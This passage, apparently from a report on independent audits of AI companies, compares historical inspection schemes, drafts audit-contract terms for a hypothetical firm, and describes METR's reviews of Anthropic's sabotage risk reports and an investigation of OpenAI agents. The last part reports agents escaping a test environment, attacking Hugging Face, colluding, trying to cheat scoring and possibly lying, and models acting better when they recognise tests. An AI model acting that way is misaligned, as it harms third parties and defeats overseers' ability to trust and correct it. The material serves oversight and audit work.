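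Voluntary inspection did not cover every owner. Railway locomotives had a very bad record of explosions, and Fitch noted that most locomotives were uninsured. A federal commission had begun to regulate their design and inspection a few years before he wrote, and the number of explosions seemed to be falling, though he had only a year or two of figures. An AI developer that never buys insurance is in the same position as those railways, and only a law is likely to make it accept inspection.

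### Electrical goods

Electric lighting gave fire insurers a new reason to inspect. William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, went to Chicago to examine the installations at the 1893 World's Fair. The following year he opened a small testing laboratory there with insurers' support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, and tested whether wires, switches and other products were likely to start a fire or shock someone.

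Manufacturers paid for the tests because insurers and city inspectors looked for UL's approval before they accepted an installation. UL published lists of the products that passed and left out those that failed, so a buyer could not tell a failed product from one that nobody had submitted. This protected manufacturers from embarrassment while still warning buyers away from unlisted goods. From 1906, UL's inspectors also visited factories, and manufacturers put its label on goods that matched the tested sample.

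Cities relied on UL's approval long before the federal government did. Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, and the first rules under it, in 1971, named UL and another laboratory that insurers had set up. This protected the two private organisations from competition until 1988, when a federal programme began to recognise any laboratory that could meet published criteria. A law on AI audits could avoid this problem by defining what an auditor must be able to do instead of naming particular auditors.

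UL had an advantage over AI auditors because it could test a lamp until it burned out and assume that other lamps from the same factory would behave in much the same way. An AI auditor needs the company's permission to see the training records or the unfiltered model, and the company may change the model the following week.

### Hospitals and the burned list

Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon, wanted hospitals to follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and to publish the results. He helped persuade the American College of Surgeons, founded in 1913, to take up hospital standards. The College also had trouble assessing applicants, because it asked them to submit records of their cases and many hospitals kept records too poor to judge anyone by.

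In 1917 the College wrote a one-page standard. A hospital had to organise its doctors into a staff, admit only competent, licensed doctors to it, and hold regular meetings to review their work. It also had to keep proper records and have a laboratory and X-ray equipment. The standard did not cover how many patients recovered, the question that had interested Codman most.

The College's inspectors visited 692 hospitals with at least 100 beds in 1918. By the usual count, 89 passed, or 13 percent, and the 603 that failed included some of the country's most famous hospitals. The College announced the totals in October 1919 at a meeting in the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York. Its leaders reportedly burned the list of names in the hotel's furnace to keep it from the press. The details of that story may be embellished, but the names of the hospitals that failed never became public.

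Hospitals kept cooperating with the American College of Surgeons, which continued to inspect them at its own expense and publish the names of those it approved. By 1950, more than 3,200 hospitals had its approval. The cost had become too much for one organisation, so in 1951 the College joined with other medical and hospital associations to create what is now called the Joint Commission.

The federal government gave this approval legal weight in 1965, when it created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. A hospital had to meet certain conditions before Medicare would pay it, and Congress treated accreditation by the Joint Commission as proof that it met nearly all of them. A hospital without accreditation could ask for a state inspection instead. The original law also stopped officials from setting health and safety requirements higher than the Joint Commission's,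 which hospitals and doctors had written for themselves. Congress removed this limit in 1972 and told officials to check some accredited hospitals themselves.

### Whether hiding the first results helped

The College had good reason to fear publishing its list. Its members worked at the 603 hospitals that had failed, and those hospitals could have refused to let inspectors back in. Publication would also have given them a shared interest in discrediting the survey. Because the results stayed secret, a hospital could start keeping proper records and pass the next inspection without ever admitting that it had failed the first.

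The later growth in approvals is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. The College treated all failing hospitals alike, so nobody can compare the effects of publishing failures with those of hiding them. Medicine was also improving quickly, and the published lists of approved hospitals put pressure on hospitals that were left off. Not every scheme needed secrecy. The committee that accredited American health plans in the 1990s published its refusals from the start, and many plans still applied.

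Health plans, however, could wait to apply until they expected to pass. The College inspected large hospitals whether or not they were ready, and nearly nine in ten failed. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the first inspection covers a whole industry and most of the industry is likely to do badly. The six companies in the White House accord may be in that position, because they have all promised to hire auditors by the same date and so can't wait until their safeguards are in order.

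The secrecy that reassured hospitals was bad for patients. In 1919 someone who needed an operation could read that most large hospitals were below standard but could not find out which ones. The secrecy also continued after the reason for it had gone. Federal law still prevents Medicare's officials from publishing most of the Joint Commission's inspection reports. In 2017 the officials proposed that accreditors publish the reports themselves, then withdrew the proposal.

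The stock exchange handled its 1933 inquiry better. It also kept the auditors' answers private, but it saved the records, discussed the faults with each company and set out the general lessons within nine months. Insurers likewise knew which boilers were dangerous and could refuse to cover them. If the College really burned its only list, it could not later show which hospitals had improved.

An AI company might reasonably ask for some privacy in its first audit. But its board and an outside party that can penalize the company should still get the full report, and the privacy should end on a fixed date. Otherwise the company gets the same privacy the hospitals had, and the public may wait just as long to see the results.

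### The four cases side by side

| | Company accounts | Boilers | Electrical goods | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who first wanted inspection | Investors, and managers who needed their money | Engineers and insurers | Fire insurers | Surgeons |
| Why the first ones accepted | Their shares were easier to sell | They got insurance and fewer explosions | Insurers and city inspectors trusted the approval | Approval brought prestige, and failure stayed private |
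| What the public saw | Accounts with an auditor's statement | Totals of defects, without owners' names | Products that passed | At first only totals, later the approved hospitals |
| Time until a law | At least 34 years (1900 to 1934) | About 41 years (1866 to 1907) | 77 years (1894 to 1971) for federal rules | 47 years (1918 to 1965) |
| What the law copied | Private auditors, paid by the company | The engineers' code and the insurers' inspectors | Approval by private laboratories | Private accreditation |

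The dates are approximate because the schemes began gradually and some local rules came earlier. Massachusetts already required a safety plug in every boiler before Brockton. But each voluntary scheme had decades of trial and error before a major law relied on it. Illinois passed its audit law in 2026, the same year as the first deep outside reviews of AI companies, so its lawmakers had much less experience to draw on.

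It took outside events to turn the voluntary schemes into laws. Members of Congress introduced several bills on the sale of securities between 1919 and 1922, but all of them failed, and the idea revived only after a stock market crash. Explosions prompted the law in Massachusetts, and a vast new spending programme prompted the one for hospitals. The schemes mainly influenced what the laws contained, because lawmakers in a hurry copy what is available, including its faults. James Landis, one of the lawyers who drafted the 1933 securities law, recalled that he and two colleagues wrote the first version in a few days, starting from a British law.

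### How far AI resembles these cases

Boiler explosions were frequent, and anyone could see where they had happened. The nuclear and chemical industries also strengthened their safety programmes after highly visible disasters. AI has had security incidents, but the worst harms that people fear from it have not happened, and some would be hard to trace to a particular model. Advocates of AI audits therefore have to rely largely on near misses and test results, which are easier to dispute than a visible disaster.

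Boiler insurers also had better incentives. An early Hartford policy paid only $750 for a boiler, far less than the about $250,000 of property destroyed in the Brockton explosion. Hartford's inspections still guarded against disasters, because the corrosion that caused a small accident could also cause a large one. In AI, small and large risks often have different causes, so even if AI insurance grows as boiler insurance did, insurers may not inspect for the largest risks.

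Boilers changed slowly too. The one in Brockton was 14 years old. Annual inspections made sense because most corrosion takes months or years to become dangerous. AI companies change their models and filters constantly, so a yearly inspection is much less useful unless somebody also monitors changes in between. Accounting is a closer comparison. A company's business changes every day, and auditors deal with this partly by checking the controls used to produce the figures. An AI auditor could similarly check who has the authority to change a safety filter and whether the company tests the model again afterwards.

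An inspector could also measure whether a boiler held a given pressure. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety as directly, so auditing AI is more like inspecting hospitals, where the College checked records and meetings because it had no agreed way to compare results. That was a reasonable place to start, because neither hospitals nor AI companies can learn from their mistakes if they keep no record of them. But an approved hospital could still have poor surgeons, and an AI company could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model. Auditors who check only an AI company's procedures should say so plainly.

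### Schemes that died

These four schemes have well-known histories because they all survived long enough to influence a law. If sixteen other industries had tried voluntary inspection and their schemes had collapsed, these four would look the same, and a reader might conclude that voluntary inspection usually works. Nobody has a full list of the failures, so these cases can show only what was present when schemes succeeded, not how likely an AI scheme is to succeed.

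Companies failed even in the successful industries. Hartford's first American competitor specialising in boilers, the American Steam Boiler Insurance Company, opened in 1883 and closed after what Fitch called a "brief and somewhat erratic career". He did not explain why it closed, so it is unclear from his account whether it inspected too little, charged too little or was unlucky.

Codman's plan failed as well. He opened his own hospital in Boston in 1911, followed up his patients and published the results, including his and his colleagues' errors. He invited other hospitals to do the same, but they declined. His hospital closed within a few years, and the College went ahead with a standard that required records and meetings. This is some evidence that the College was right to be cautious, since its scheme, which kept failures private, outlasted his. But Codman had no insurer, stock exchange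 or government behind him, and he had publicly mocked the leading doctors of Boston, whose cooperation he needed.

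## Agreeing the terms of a first audit

Suppose a large customer has changed the minds of Tarnbrook's directors, and they now want an audit. They and the auditor must make about ten decisions that will determine whether anyone should believe the report. They have few contracts to copy because, as Brundage and colleagues note, companies usually give outsiders confidential access under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public.

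Three organisations have published advice from different positions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its member companies do or have considered, and is most useful on technical testing. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation GovAI, sets out a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each of six practical decisions. This helps in bargaining, because Tarnbrook could accept the comprehensive option on evidence and a more modest one on timing. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", so a draft contract that both sides find comfortable deserves a second look.

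### The question and the scope

Tarnbrook's lawyers will want a narrow question, because an auditor with an open brief could find almost anything. But the question also has to matter to readers. Two early audits of hiring software show what can go wrong and how to avoid it.

HireVue sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. In January 2021 it announced that an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing had found that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the audit and objected that it covered only one use of the software. The audit had not examined the facial analysis that had drawn most of the criticism and that HireVue was abandoning. It may have assessed that one use well, but HireVue's publicity implied much broader findings.

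Its competitor pymetrics used computer games to screen job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University checked whether its software met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under the rule, if 50 percent of men pass a test, at least 40 percent of women should pass. The company gave the researchers its source code and paid roughly $100,000 for the work. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues published the questions, the method and the funding source in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021).

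The software passed. Readers of the paper could see that the audit had not tested whether the games picked out good workers. They could also see that four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, which is a real weakness. The audit was still more useful to outsiders than HireVue's because they could judge for themselves how much it proved.

A law's scope can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

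A narrow question for Tarnbrook would be "Does the public chatbot refuse the questions in our biology test?" An auditor could answer it in a fortnight, but readers would learn little from the answer. A better question is "Can an amateur get meaningful help with a pathogen from any copy of the model that customers or staff can use?" Tarnbrook can limit its exposure by leaving other subjects, such as cyberattacks, for a later audit. In return, the auditor should be free to follow up anything relevant to the question, and the first page of the report should list what the auditor did not examine.

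The contract should also specify what kind of work the auditor will do. The auditor could confirm Tarnbrook's own assessment by rerunning its tests and checking its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating reruns on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, which is a sensible way to save money. The auditor could instead apply independent methods, which the forum thinks may be worth adding as a model approaches a threshold. The forum's definition of third-party assessment also includes outside experts designing tests for a company's internal use. Tarnbrook might benefit from such help but should not call it an audit, because the experts would be doing the company's own safety work.

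### The criteria

GovAI's paper proposes that reviewers check whether a company is complying with its own safety framework. This is the easiest criterion for Tarnbrook to accept, because its staff wrote the framework. American accountants started in a similar way in the 1930s, by reporting whether each company had followed its chosen methods. The weakness is that a company can pass easily if its framework is lax, or loosen a strict one halfway through the audit.

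A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and companies do not make standard claims about it that an outsider could prove or disprove. They publish scores on tests of how well their models behave, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

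This objection is strong against an audit that reports only a pass or fail, but weaker against one that publishes its evidence and reasoning, because other researchers can then challenge the measure as well as the result. Cotra herself argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment.

The auditor could therefore give two separate opinions, one on whether Tarnbrook followed its policy as it stood on the day both sides signed the contract, and one on whether the policy is good enough for the risk. The auditor must also be free to conclude that the evidence does not settle either question. Financial auditors can do this by issuing a disclaimer of opinion.

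Tarnbrook may fear that the auditor will invent an impossible standard at the last minute. The two sides can reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before testing starts, what "amateur" and "meaningful help" mean. The auditor should still choose the tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a quiz on pathogens may measure ordinary knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A test can also be too easy to give any warning, or so hard that a model fails it but can still do dangerous things. An outsider should look for such flaws while the designs can still change.

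### Choosing the auditor and declaring conflicts

Tarnbrook will want an auditor who understands its models and can keep secrets, but readers of the audit will worry that Tarnbrook has picked a friend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in testing frontier models, including the ways such tests can mislead. It also asks that evaluators be independent, meaning that they hold no shares in Anthropic and do not depend on it.

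Few firms have every skill an audit needs. Desai points out that technical evaluators know how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and weigh evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to supply the skills they lack. For Tarnbrook, a testing laboratory and an accounting firm could work under one lead auditor, who would be responsible for the conclusion.

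Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins. The disclosure should cover more than shareholdings. A consulting firm that helps customers install Tarnbrook's model, or hopes to next year, could lose far more than the audit fee if it criticised the model.

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR runs on donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it has been unable to mitigate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced how it designed the process. Other auditors should be as candid, because readers can't see this kind of dependence in a list of payments.

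If Tarnbrook chose its auditor alone, readers of the audit report would have to trust its motives. It could instead propose three qualified firms and let someone else pick, such as its insurer or a large customer. Tarnbrook could still exclude a firm it distrusted, and no firm would owe the job entirely to Tarnbrook's management. The report should name any auditor that Tarnbrook dismissed in the previous three years, so that readers can see whether it has been replacing auditors to find a lenient one.

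### Who pays

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Large polluters there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants for two years.

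In the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, and engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements at the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to make an average plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants if emissions follow a bell curve. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

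Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the problem was how plants hired and paid auditors, and that the auditors themselves did not need to be replaced.

The researchers changed several things together, so nobody can be sure how much each one contributed. The regulator could also punish polluters, which gave the plants a reason to clean up once the readings were accurate. In most places, AI auditing has no such regulator yet. It also has no agreed equivalent of a pollution meter and too few qualified firms for a proper lottery. But auditors have the same incentive to please a paying client, and it is probably stronger where their judgement is harder to check.

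AI companies know that this is a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but says pooled or government funding would be better. The Frontier Model Forum also lists sustainable funding as an area that still needs work.

Tarnbrook can copy much of the Gujarat arrangement without waiting for a common fund. It can pay the whole fee to a neutral party on signing, and that party releases it when the auditor delivers the report, whatever the findings. It can sign a three-year contract and give up the right to cancel after a bad report. It can also pay a second team, chosen by someone else, to repeat some of the work.

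These repeat checks can make honesty more profitable than hiding faults. Suppose an auditor expects $1 million in profit from Tarnbrook's next contract and would lose it by reporting a serious fault. Suppose also that a second team has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the fault if the auditor hides it, and that an auditor caught hiding one would lose $6 million of future work. The expected loss from hiding the fault is 0.2 × $6 million = $1.2 million, which is more than the $1 million at stake, so reporting it is more profitable. If the chance is only 1 in 10, the expected loss falls to $600,000 and hiding the fault becomes more profitable.

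### Access to models, records and staff

Companies fear leaks most when they give evaluators access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. One person familiar with the talks said two precautions were under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from other companies until they finished at the first.

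Both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test went badly if a colleague is in the room to watch the evaluator. A ban on working at two companies would make an evaluator more dependent on one client and less able to compare companies' safeguards. It would also require more experts, who are scarce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six inside Anthropic. If each of the six companies in the White House accord wanted its own team of that size, the industry would need 36 evaluators at once.

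It is better for the evaluator to control who knows what. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Tarnbrook could require similar restrictions and bar the named individuals who see its training methods from related work for a rival for six months. Their employer could still assign other people to audit the rival.

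The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also wants assessors to prove they can protect confidential information before they receive any. Brundage and colleagues would instead base access on the level of assurance the audit is meant to provide. The two positions are compatible only if someone other than the company decides what information is necessary.

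The auditor could choose what to see, and Tarnbrook could choose where and how to show it. For instance, two members of the audit team might read the training records in a locked room at Tarnbrook's office and leave with notes but no copies. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise records too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then need a way to check the summaries. If Tarnbrook refuses a request, the auditor should disclose the refusal in its report.

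To repeat Tarnbrook's tests, the auditor needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact questions and the scoring rules. A version with little safety training may also help, because it shows what someone could do if they got past the safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, documents describe how the company meant a system to work, which may not match how it works in practice. The auditor should therefore also be able to interview staff without their managers present, and Tarnbrook should promise in writing not to punish anyone for what they say.

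### Correcting errors and fixing faults

An auditor may misread a log or test the wrong version of a model, and Tarnbrook will want to catch such mistakes before publication. Readers will worry that Tarnbrook will use its review to soften the report. In its pilot, METR sent companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. It then made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

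Tarnbrook may also want time to fix faults before the audit is published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors include this. The delay can benefit the public as well as the company, because criminals can use a published flaw in a safety filter until it is fixed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other firms' software, normally gives those firms 90 days to fix them.

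The contract should set separate periods for factual corrections and repairs, because correcting a wrong date takes much less time than rebuilding a filter. Tarnbrook could have 14 days to submit factual corrections in writing, with evidence. The auditor would decide which to accept and keep a record of all of them for the board. That record would also protect Tarnbrook against suspicion that it had rewritten the findings. Tarnbrook could have up to 30 days for ordinary repairs and up to 90 days to repair flaws that criminals could exploit. The report would then describe the faults and their repairs, including any faults that remained at the deadline.

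### Redaction

A redaction right lets a company remove information from the auditor's report before publication. Removing the exact wording that defeats a safety filter is easy to defend, but removing trade secrets can be harder to justify. A person who has dealt with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial trade secrets can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power Tarnbrook used to train a model is valuable to its rivals and also relevant to how dangerous the model might be.

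METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) summarises the transparency terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The review also describes every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions.

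These terms prevent the worst abuse, a report that looks complete when it isn't, but they leave METR to decide which redactions matter. METR called this a subjective judgement in its pilot. In that pilot, companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and this didn't trigger a warning in the summary, so a reader would have seen the right conclusion with less evidence for it.

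Tarnbrook and its auditor could go further by listing in advance the only grounds for redaction:

- details that would help someone misuse or steal the model
- training methods that rivals could copy
- personal information about staff or users
- information that the law requires the company to keep secret

Tarnbrook could not cut a fault from the published report just because it was embarrassing. The auditor's conclusion and assurance level would always stay in. The report would mark each cut and give the reason for it, and the board would get the uncut version. If the two sides disagreed about a cut, a referee both had accepted at the start, such as a retired judge, could read the passage and rule within a week. Cuts to protect trade secrets could expire after a year unless the referee extended them.

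### Publication and its deadline

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously because the matter was private.

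Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, gives the timing and the companies' replies. The two people said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

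The sources' account of the private talks is hard to check, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. Its reason for approving reports by new firms is understandable, since an inexperienced evaluator may misinterpret a test. But a company's first audit will often involve a firm that is new to it, so the company would have the most control over the report readers have most reason to doubt. Tarnbrook could address inexperience by pairing a new firm with an experienced one and correcting errors in the usual way.

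A company without a veto can still delay a report until few people care about it. METR's review of 5 November covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. The review was useful for judging Anthropic's reasoning, but customers wanting to know about the latest model would have needed something newer.

Tarnbrook could reasonably ask for three months to settle redactions and make repairs, but readers need the main conclusion sooner. The auditor could publish a one-page summary 30 days after testing ends and the full report by day 90. If a dangerous flaw was still unrepaired on day 30, the auditor would say in the summary that a serious flaw existed, without explaining how to exploit it. The auditor would need no further permission to publish on either date, so Tarnbrook could not delay publication by failing to reply.

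### What the company may say about the result

Most people will hear about the audit from Tarnbrook, not from the auditor. Its marketing staff will want to announce that "independent experts have confirmed our model is safe", but an AAL-1 auditor would have concluded only that a few weeks of testing found no problem.

A complete ban on publicity would remove much of Tarnbrook's reason for having an audit. The auditor could instead write a short statement that the company may use freely if it quotes it in full and links to the report. The statement would include the question, the model version, the date, the assurance level and the main exclusions. Tarnbrook could say more with the auditor's consent. If it exaggerated the result, as Engler accused HireVue of doing, the auditor should be free to correct the claim publicly despite its duty of confidentiality.

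The rule should also apply to sales presentations and letters to officials. A misleading claim to a government buyer could do more harm than one in a press release, and fewer people would be able to notice it.

### What follows a bad finding

The company has to respond to a bad finding as well as publish it. Desai notes that under the White House accord, companies' internal teams should deal with the risks auditors identify, while an independent board committee oversees the findings and responses. She adds that this process can fail if the company persuades the auditor to narrow or soften the finding.

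Tarnbrook would find it very hard to accept an auditor with the power to stop a launch, since a mistake by the auditor could cost the company months of sales. But if the auditor can only make recommendations, managers can ignore them. A middle course is to make the board decide how to respond to each serious finding. Directors would have 30 days to explain in writing whether Tarnbrook would fix the fault, restrict the model or accept the risk, and why. The auditor would retest any repair and publish the result and the board's answer.

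Some dangers are too urgent to leave for 30 days. If the auditor finds that an unfiltered copy of the model is available to anyone on the internet, it should tell the chair of the board within a day. The contract should also let it warn the relevant government agency if the company does not act promptly. Tarnbrook's lawyers may resist this clause, but without it an auditor could know about an urgent threat to the public and have no lawful way to warn anyone outside the company.

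The company might also try to end the audit once the findings look bad. METR offered companies in its pilot a "silent exit", which made taking part less risky, but readers could not be sure whether the companies in the final report were the only ones that had taken part. If three of six companies left quietly because their results were poor, the other three would make the industry look safer than it was. In a first audit that a company has already announced, either side should be able to leave, but both should have to disclose that the audit ended early, and the auditor should be free to explain why.

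### A model agreement

The time limits below suit an audit that takes a few months. If any term marked "Essential" is missing, the audit is worthless to outsiders, because they could not tell an honest good result from one the company had arranged.

| Subject | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Question and scope | The auditor answers one written question about every copy of the model in use, and may follow up anything relevant. The report's first page lists what the auditor did not examine. | Essential |
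| Criteria | The auditor judges whether the company followed its safety policy as it stood on the day of signing, and separately whether the policy is adequate. "The evidence does not settle this" is a permitted answer. | Important |
| Choice of auditor | The company proposes three firms and an outside party picks one. | Important |
| Conflicts | The lead auditor holds no shares in the company and did not design its safeguards. The report discloses all other ties. | Essential |
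| Payment | The company pays a fixed fee to a neutral party on signing. The auditor receives it on delivery, whatever the findings. | Essential |
| Repeat checks | A second team repeats a random fifth of the work. | Important |
| Access | The auditor decides what to see, and the company decides where and how. The report lists every refusal. | Essential |
| Staff | The auditor interviews staff without their managers, and the company does not punish them for their answers. | Important |
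| Corrections | The company has 14 days to submit factual corrections in writing. The auditor alone decides the conclusion. | Essential |
| Repairs | The company has 30 days for ordinary faults and up to 90 for flaws that criminals could use. The report describes each fault and its repair. | Important |
| Redaction | The company may cut only material on the agreed list, and never the conclusion. The auditor marks every cut and states whether the conclusion depends on it. | Essential |
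| Publication | The auditor publishes a summary 30 days after testing ends and the full report by day 90, without further permission. | Essential |
| Publicity | The company quotes the auditor's statement in full. The auditor may correct false claims publicly. | Important |
| Bad findings | The board answers each serious finding in writing within 30 days. The auditor reports urgent dangers to the chair within a day, and to the government if the company does not act. | Important |
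| Early ending | Both sides announce within seven days that the audit has ended early, and the auditor may explain why. | Essential |

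## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic let reviewers in

OpenAI and Anthropic had no template agreement when they opened their records to outsiders. Both relied mainly on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the terms changed from one engagement to the next. A board like Tarnbrook's can see from the results how much such a company must reveal and how much it can withhold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

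Anthropic began the series in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk very low but not negligible. It described the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day.

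The second review has a fuller account of the process. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and asked its staff more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a draft after two weeks and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 12 March.

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but had two main objections to the reasoning. The model might recognise a test and behave better than usual, which would make good results misleading. Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities beyond a small staff survey. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before launch would not have had that reassurance.

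Some of what METR learned was not in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than earlier ones at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment behind this finding had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

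Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report. METR had read all five and thought publishing them would have hurt Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although METR would have released part of one. METR also reworded a minor point in its own review to reveal less about the model's training. These changes were small, but Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR disclosed this and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

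Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended the first review to readers because it covers Anthropic's original report. This is a good arrangement for any first audit, because the company gets credit for its corrections and readers can still see what needed correcting.

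METR was more critical in May, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest option was a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 49 percent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

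Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It had already disclosed the five answers, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the questionnaire and thought its title and wording might have steered staff towards reassuring answers.

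METR (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Anthropic again had a veto but redacted nothing from this review. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. The review took two months and did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

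### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. OpenAI agreed to an investigation the next day.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, did the work. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. It answers seven questions about matters such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

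The agreement left out much that an auditor would want to examine. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on site. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 logs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more logs for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. Without that visit, they would have based their report on about a fifth of those logs. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had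 locked away after the attack.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat, whereas The Decoder had earlier described the goal as stealing the test answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

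Defense One (2026) reported that the incident was much more sophisticated than people had realised. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a "major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Hugging Face could count the agents' actions from its own records, but nobody outside OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's permission.

The amount of material seriously limited the investigation. Many of the logs were far too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to have AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had lied. Using this model to review the evidence created a conflict of interest,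 but most of the material would otherwise have gone unread.

### What OpenAI removed

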